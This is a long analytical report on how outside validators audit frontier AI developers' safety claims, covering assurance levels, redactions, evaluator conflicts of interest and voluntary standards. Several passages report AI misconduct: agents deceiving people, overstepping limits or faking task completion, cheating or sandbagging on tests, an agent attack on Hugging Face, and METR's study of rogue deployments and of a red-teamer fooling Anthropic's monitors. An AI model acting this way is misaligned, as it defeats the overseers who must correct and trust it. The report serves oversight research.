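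The reply is convincing about false alarms, because flagging a harmless model only wastes an assessment. Missing a dangerous model because it falls below the threshold is more serious. The AI Act lets the Commission designate such a model anyway, but the Commission first has to learn about it from its scientific panel or another source. Erben and colleagues also want to raise the EU threshold to 10^26, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that are unlikely to pose systemic risks. That would save regulators work, but if developers keep finding ways to get more from smaller training runs, it would also increase the number of capable models that regulators miss.

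Asking for a company's total research compute, as well as the figure for each model, could reduce this risk. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller. It bases this on projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A company-wide total would have shown this growth, which the figure for the final run did not. The total would also be easier to check against cloud bills, because nobody would have to separate training from experiments.

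## How outsiders check a frontier developer's claims

A validator with Larkfield's cloud bills could check its compute figure without trusting Larkfield. Most safety claims can't be checked against an outside record like this, so validators have to read the company's files, question its staff and attack its model. How much they can prove this way depends heavily on the terms the company agrees to beforehand.

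### A validation from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield asks a validator to check its claim that the model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. The two sides first have to agree on what would count as true, and to state it in a form that a test could refute, such as "people without scientific training, given two weeks, get no usable instructions past the filters", rather than "the model is safe". If Larkfield sets the criteria alone, it can choose ones it already meets, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own. The validator should also ask about any unfiltered version that Larkfield uses internally, because a favourable finding about the public version alone could be accurate but misleading.

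The validator next negotiates access, and developers offer very different amounts. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier gives evaluators access like an employee's. Six staff members at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, have this access. They can use company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

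Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week pilot in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI gave outside researchers limited access. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued to them stayed in the building.

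The validator then gathers evidence. At Larkfield it would read test logs and incident reports, find out who approved the release and interview the testers. It should choose the records itself, because Larkfield could otherwise show it only records from weeks that went well. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

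The validator also runs its own tests. It tries to get past the filters, then switches them off to see what the model could do if they failed. It has to confirm that customers use the same model and settings it tested, since a looser filter or a new tool can make the results obsolete even if the model has not changed. If a skilled team needs two months to find a way past the filters, a three-week test will probably miss it.

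Larkfield would normally comment on a draft of the validator's review before publication. This is fair, because the validator may have misread a log, but Larkfield may also press for softer wording. Readers can judge such changes only if they can see them. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. The original found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. This is a weaker claim than saying the risk was high, but a validator often won't be able to conclude more than that.

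A report can lose most of its content before the public sees it. After the pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose any redactions on their own. If the summary mentions no problem in some area, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators found none or OpenAI removed the passage about it.

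The last step is to follow up on the findings. The evaluators had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Even a verified fix may not last. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. They also want a new review after a serious incident, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

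### How much confidence an audit supports

Two audits can both report no serious problems but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. A level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, whatever it is, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | What auditors assume about honesty | Confidence |
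|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, used from outside with filters on or off; a little internal information | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements are largely true | No glaring problems in that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across the company | Months at least | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the samples are typical | Carelessness and several kinds of error ruled out in the areas examined |
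| AAL-3, high | All models in full; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The conclusion is highly likely to be true |
| AAL-4, very high | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Continuous | The company may be trying hard to cheat | The conclusion holds except against entirely new methods of evasion |

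At Larkfield, an AAL-1 audit could show that standard attacks get past the filters. An AAL-2 audit could reveal that managers skipped a required test before release, because auditors would read the decision records and interview the people involved. At AAL-3, the auditors should find a large training run that Larkfield had not declared. Only AAL-4 is meant to cope with a company that forges its records. Its methods include taking hardware samples apart to look for tampering and paying whistleblowers who reveal undeclared computing power.

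The largest step is probably from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 audit catches carelessness well but fraud poorly, so a company with something serious to hide might well pass it.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits several million dollars a year, though they stress that these figures are very uncertain. Even the highest is a small fraction of the billions OpenAI spends on research compute, so cost is unlikely to stop a frontier developer. Feasibility is a bigger obstacle. At the start of 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought both might become possible during 2027 if large investments began soon.

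Brundage and colleagues placed the best practice as of December 2025 at AAL-1. Most outside evaluators worked below that level, with only an ordinary user's access. They typically tested a model once and learned little about how the company made decisions, and some system cards did not name them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count a METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's authors work at METR, and others work for organisations that assess or insure AI, so they have a stake in that classification and in the wider case for auditing.

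There are good reasons to think that developers could not replace audits by publishing more. A published test result rarely shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. More capable models may also deliberately do badly on a test, which is hard to detect from the answers alone.

### METR's assessment of four developers

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed developers as companies instead of testing one model at its release. METR examined whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on negotiating the agreements.

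METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment of whether agents could start a rogue deployment, whether they might try, and whether safeguards would stop them. The assessors had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies and to non-public information, including how the companies themselves used the models.

METR tested the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. The agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

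To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, private reports by the companies and its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

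A METR researcher tested Anthropic's safeguards by spending weeks inside the company playing the role of a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors, because models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks and a monitor can read it.

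METR judged that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

An upper limit on the risk is much more useful than a statement that nobody found evidence of danger. METR says broad analysis and deep access let it state such a limit without the caveats its earlier projects needed. It said this in a progress report for its donors, so it had a reason to present the work favourably, but its argument about the risk does cover more than a test of one model could.

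The argument also depends on what the companies told METR. As evidence that monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning, METR cites the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. If one of those statements were false, a model's reasoning could read well and still misrepresent what the model was doing. An assessor would need the training records to check these statements. METR mentions the role-playing test only at Anthropic, so its view of the monitors at the other three companies probably depends more on those companies' own descriptions.

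METR also relied on facts about the models' architecture, which showed that none of the companies' most capable models could do long chains of reasoning without writing them out. Anthropic has since excluded architecture, among other subjects, from METR's employee-level access. Unless Anthropic provides this information another way, METR cannot repeat this part of the argument for newer models.

### When the conclusion is public and the evidence is not

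A developer can show assessors its evidence and then stop them from publishing it. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR analysed internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its employees. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research.

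According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

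Readers of this report therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, unlike readers of the OpenAI summary, but it is still a lot. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV mentions disagreements within METR's team. Redactions do more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

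Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. That danger is plausible, but safety and commercial interest are both reasons to hide the same facts, so an outsider can't tell which explains a particular redaction.

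A third party could help check whether a developer's redactions are justified. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at AAL-3, an oversight body should receive the unredacted reports and be able to inspect the audit itself. Earlier in 2026, no third party had this role for Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to withhold it. Under the October arrangement, METR can publicly question redactions but cannot reveal what Anthropic removed.

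Even with heavy redactions, access can reveal things that a public document hides. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower number.

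Anthropic had an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A validator can therefore agree with a company about the level of risk and still doubt its conclusion about whether its models have crossed its own threshold.

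### A government review with unpublished rules

American developers can also volunteer for a more confidential review by the government, which an executive order set up in June 2026. The government has not published the framework for this review, and a coalition has written to ask for its release.

There are good security reasons for keeping part of such a framework secret. If officials published a detailed list of the weapons-related tasks they test, attackers would learn which ones the government considers feasible. Developers could also train their models on published test questions. Government reviewers may need classified information that they could not share even with the developer.

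The government could publish which risks it examines, what access it gets, what counts as a failure and who learns of one, without revealing its questions or methods. The coalition's request is strongest for these publishable details, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a review lasted two days or two months, or whether a model could have failed.

A confidential review can still improve safety. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems in unreleased models that developers then fixed. But a customer deciding whether to buy Larkfield's model would learn almost nothing from knowing that it had been reviewed against unknown criteria. The customer might even trust the model too much, assuming the government had approved it.

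### What tests can establish

Even with full access, a validator would be limited by the tests themselves. Attacking the filters can show that they can fail, but it can't prove that they will hold.

Suppose a validator tries 300 attacks, chosen at random from those that novices might attempt, and none succeeds. If the filters failed 1 percent of the time, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the true failure rate is probably lower. But it could easily be 0.5 percent, since the chance of all 300 attacks failing would then be about 22 percent. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. The real risk may be higher, because attackers learn from their failures and share what works.

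The calculation also assumes that the validator knows which attacks to try. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators rarely publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. They add that red-teaming results depend on the testers' skill, and that many benchmarks are of poor quality, have leaked into training data or may not measure the intended ability. For example, a model that correctly answers exam questions about viruses may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

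Models can also distort their scores by cheating, which makes them look more capable than they are, or by underperforming on purpose, which would make a dangerous model look safe. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains how METR dealt with this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's own answers to an "assurance checklist", which made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

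With today's methods, a validator can be very confident that a particular safeguard failed or that a company broke its own written rule. It can also say that a team with stated skills, access and time did not find a particular danger. A validator can put an upper limit on risk, as METR did in May, but this takes a lot of inside information, and the limit may be out of date within months. No validator can currently certify that a frontier model is safe, and a standard that required such a certificate would reward the least careful auditors.

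### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to bring in outside checkers when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee.

The accord's scope is promising. The internal controls and the board committee concern the company as a whole, which outside assessments have mostly neglected. The accord also includes xAI, one of the least transparent developers, so a competent auditor with real access there would be a clear gain.

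Under the timetable announced on 3 December, the companies have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, and until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards and complete a review by the board committee. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has settled the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The month between the deadlines might just be enough for a short AAL-1 audit of one system, but an AAL-2 audit would take months. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract, before any audit work had begun.

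The words "auditor or evaluator" also leave companies a wide choice. Larkfield could satisfy them by hiring a firm to attack its filters, without having anyone from outside check its security. The accord sets no minimum for how much access or time the outsiders get, and does not require the companies to publish what they find. A bad finding could still have an effect if it reached directors who were willing to delay a release, but customers and rival companies might never hear of it. They would also find it hard to judge a good finding, because the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor.

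## Who chooses, pays and protects the validator

Suppose Larkfield pays a validator $500,000 for an audit and expects to buy another every year. A validator that hopes to keep the work for four more years could lose $2 million by writing a harsh report. It can protect that income without lying, by accepting a narrower scope, giving Larkfield the benefit of the doubt when a log is ambiguous, or describing a serious fault mildly. Larkfield doesn't need to threaten anyone, because if it replaces a validator after a harsh report, other firms that want the contract can guess why.

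This conflict of interest arises whenever a company chooses and pays its own auditor, and it is worse when the auditor also does consulting work for the company. Arthur Andersen audited the American energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. One scandal can't show how common such behaviour is or what would stop it, but an experiment in India investigated both questions for one industry.

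### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Normally, the factory picks and pays an auditor, who measures its emissions and reports them to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on a different system, covering 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to the new system, and the rest stayed in the old one.

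| | Ordinary system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Who re-checked the readings | Usually nobody | A second team, for a random sample |
| What the auditor gained from accuracy | Nothing, and perhaps a lost client | In the second year, a bonus for readings close to the re-checks |

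The researchers also had emissions measured independently in both groups to check the auditors' reports. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would let the plants pass.

Under the changed system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant in the changed system would be cleaner than about 58 percent of plants in the old one, instead of 50 percent. Plants were assigned to the changed system at random, so these differences can't be explained by self-selection, which makes the studies of EITI hard to interpret.

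The trial is strong evidence that the whole package worked, but it can't show how much each part contributed, because the plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and re-checks together. The fall in pollution also depended on the reports going to a regulator that could order a plant to close, which gave plants good reason to clean up once they could no longer buy a false reading. If Larkfield's validator reported to nobody with such power, the same reforms might make its reports accurate without changing anything Larkfield did.

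### Which parts would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, since it needs little more than a fund and a formula for contributions. Random assignment would be harder because evaluators are few and specialised. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, says there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Far fewer can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If validators were drawn at random from the whole field, biologists could be assigned to inspect Larkfield's software for monitoring its agents.

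A third party could instead pick the validator at random from a shortlist of teams qualified in each subject. Even with three teams on the list, Larkfield could no longer replace a harsh validator with a gentle one. But there are so few frontier developers that every team would expect to work with Larkfield again, and some team members might hope to be hired there. Random assignment would therefore remove less of the pressure to be lenient than it did in Gujarat.

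Re-checks work well for chimneys because two honest teams should get similar readings. How well attacks on Larkfield's filters work depends on the testers' skill, so a mismatch would be weak evidence that either team had been lenient. A re-checker could still run the same attacks on the same version of the model or read the same access logs, which depends less on skill.

The accuracy bonus has a similar problem, because nobody knows the true failure rate. Paying validators for each fault they find would encourage them to exaggerate, whereas auditors in Gujarat gained nothing by overstating a plant's pollution. A scheme could hide known weaknesses in a test version of the model and pay more to teams that find them, which would at least expose a validator that wasn't trying.

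### What evaluators live on now

METR relies on donations. It uses AI companies' products for free but takes no payment from the companies or their employees. This policy would rule out a fee for its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. But METR has disclosed that the free computing power and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. NPR quotes Robin Bloomfield, a founder of a British safety consultancy, who thinks such overlaps are hard to avoid because anyone with the right expertise has probably met the people they assess.

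Donors can have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that many evaluators have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. Even if a donor with shares in one developer never mentioned them to an evaluator, the evaluator would know it could lose that donor's funding.

Commercial evaluators have more direct conflicts. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluators would come from the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press releases. Accenture's position resembles Andersen's at Enron,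 although nobody has shown that the possible conflict affected Accenture's work.

Assurance firms, which already audit companies' security and privacy controls, are also entering the field. Their clients normally pay them, as Gujarat's factories paid their auditors, but the firms work under professional rules on independence and can lose their accreditation. They know more about controls and records than about how models behave. Some now combine audits of controls with tests of models. For example, a professional body for accountants and an AI insurance company have announced a joint service that pairs an audit of security controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

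An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for access and time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit into five days, but got only four. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A validator may soften its report to keep access to the next model, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

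### The Forum's letter and the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for evaluators, tried to change these terms with an open letter on 18 September 2026. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit if its demands were met. The forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions.

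Two months later Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator whose head of governance chairs the Forum, published *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which gives the terms of a six-week pilot at OpenAI. The table compares the conditions with those terms.

| The letter's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| **Independence:** evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts. Developers do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to their findings | Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each staff member |
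| **Different viewpoints:** several expert organisations, free to publish their disagreements | Transluce is one of four assessors |
| **Transparency:** evaluators publish methods, findings and terms, with redactions only for a limited time and for a few stated reasons, and can speak freely to the board | OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models. A board committee gets the full report |
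| **Protection from retaliation:** safeguards against lawsuits, and funding that survives an unflattering report | Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. The published terms include no guarantee of future funding or access |
| **Access:** equivalent to that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments | Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's |

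The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious departure from the letter, because the public won't learn from Transluce how OpenAI's unreleased models behave. But the board committee will see those results, and Transluce can say publicly if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

OpenAI says it can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible reasons, but a company could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Critics in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also object that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection is sound, because a developer that negotiates with each assessor separately can offer the next one whatever terms the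 weakest one accepted.

None of the letter's five conditions takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer, a change that was central to the Gujarat reform. Larkfield could meet all five and still replace a harsh evaluator with a milder one the following year.

The Forum's AEF-1 standard turns part of this programme into rules and a checklist that set minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. A developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts. The standard also advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. METR used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report, Transluce used it to evaluate how models respond to people with mental health problems, and SecureBio bases its own principles on it. Readers learned from SecureBio's disclosure that it had worked for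 four days instead of 20, but the standard did not get it more time.

Bak-Coleman found several conflicts of interest that the checklist could miss. The checklist's employment question covers only evaluation staff who currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have hidden the talks. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

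The standard also bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, took investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. Goodfire's ties to OpenAI are also unusual. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks much like contract work.

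Some of these gaps would be easy to close. AEF-1 could include questions about the past four years and about job offers, and it could bar anyone from joining a developer for a year after evaluating it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. But no checklist can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, because that hope depends on who does the inviting.

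### The dismissals at OpenAI

Validators also need the developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that they were dismissed over allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

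Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report reposted by the radio station KJZZ. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

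Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get her access removed. All three signed a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

OpenAI rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

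OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule and a manager can enforce it more strictly against a critic. But the dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An engineer who knows that the company's main contact for METR lost his job over something he told METR, but not what he said, will probably say less to the next evaluator.

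Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. At least at first it didn't, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. But another of the four, Apollo Research, can speak freely only with OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

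A list like this protects the employees on it, who know they are allowed to talk, but not an employee elsewhere in the company who has seen something alarming and may know what the assessors have missed. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse.

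The Forum's letter would not have settled the dispute, because its condition on retaliation protects only evaluators. The signatories want evaluators to have candid one-to-one conversations with staff but ask for no protection for the staff. A standard could require members to put in writing what employees may tell a validator, and to let someone outside the company review any dismissal connected with those conversations.

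### Comparing the remedies

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a pooled fund. They estimate that each large company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. At current estimates of audit costs, $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 limited audits or up to ten deeper ones. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them between companies after a set period. Developers that retaliated would face sanctions.

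This would deal with the fee and the choice together, as the Gujarat reform did. But capital spending is a poor basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending. Contributors could also weaken the fund by threatening to leave, unless they had committed for several years. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to provide the first money. The fund would then have the problem it is meant to solve until it had its own board and income.

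Third-party assignment doesn't need a pooled fund. Larkfield could pay the fee, as long as somebody else chose the validator and Larkfield had no veto. EITI shows that members of a voluntary scheme will accept assessors they didn't choose, since its Secretariat picks the team that assesses each country. A developer would still want to exclude a team that had poor security or ties to a competitor. Letting the developer appeal to the assigning body, which would publish the reasons, would be safer than giving the developer a veto.

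Avani Desai, chief executive of the assurance firm Schellman, makes a persuasive case for accreditation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that the White House Accord does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if developers had to buy it. Her criticism of the accord is still accurate, and she acknowledges that assurance firms and technical evaluators each lack some of the other's skills. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about what qualifications evaluators should have.

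Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms and gives the rest something to lose, but it doesn't change who hires them. Auditors in Gujarat already needed the state's approval before the trial began, and they still didn't report most violations. Strict requirements could also exclude nonprofits that know how to test models but have never had their own work professionally audited, when there are already too few validators.

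If governments paid the evaluators, the evaluators' income would depend on a public budget rather than on a developer or a donor. Budget problems have already delayed Nigeria's EITI checks. A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may also prefer a mild report, and it can keep a bad one secret.

Using several evaluators makes a lenient report easier to notice only if they examine the same thing. OpenAI's four assessors will mostly examine different things. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. This covers more ground than four assessments of the same subject would, but it gives readers few chances to compare conclusions about the same question.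 OpenAI also decides which of the four it invites back.

For a voluntary standard, the best starting point seems to be to have a third party assign validators and to pay them from a pool, because both were tested in Gujarat and the sums are small for a frontier developer. Overlapping assessments of the most important claims would partly replace the re-checks. None of this gives a validator enough time or access, so Kokotajlo wants a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. Without such a law, members would have to agree by contract in advance to admit whichever team the third party sends and give it at least 20 business days.

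## Penalties and legal force behind voluntary standards

A validator with enough time, access and independence can establish that Larkfield broke the standard. Larkfield's response depends largely on how much the finding harms it.

### A simple model of compliance

Suppose Larkfield is purely self-interested. Following the standard costs it an amount c, perhaps because it has to delay a release while it rebuilds its filters. If it breaks the standard, there is a probability p that someone catches it, and it then loses an amount L. Larkfield complies when

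c < p × L

In this invented example, compliance costs $20 million and a company that gets caught loses $50 million.

| Chance of getting caught (p) | Expected loss (p × L) | Cost of compliance (c) | Larkfield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $15 million | $20 million | Break the standard |
| 0.6 | $30 million | $20 million | Comply |

Larkfield will comply if p is above 0.4. A good validator could raise p from 0.3 to 0.6, and Larkfield would then comply without a larger penalty. But validation doesn't change L. If L is zero, the expected loss is zero however good the validator is, and Larkfield will save its $20 million by not complying.

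The model leaves out some important factors. Larkfield's executives may sincerely worry about the harm their AI could do, and may also fear losing staff who are hard to replace. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. A validator can also help a company that wants to comply but doesn't know about a fault, as METR and Redwood did when they found holes in OpenAI's monitoring. The model is most useful for understanding a company that knows about a fault and would rather not fix it.

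### Where the loss could come from

A scheme can expel a member, but expulsion is a penalty only if the member benefits from belonging. A poor country suspended from EITI can lose aid, whereas Chevron left with little obvious harm. The White House Accord has no announced penalty. When a reporter asked whether the agreement was binding, President Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

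Developers who try to punish each other may also get into legal trouble. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust concerns, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to "pace" development. It would probably be safer for a body that the developers don't run to decide on suspensions.

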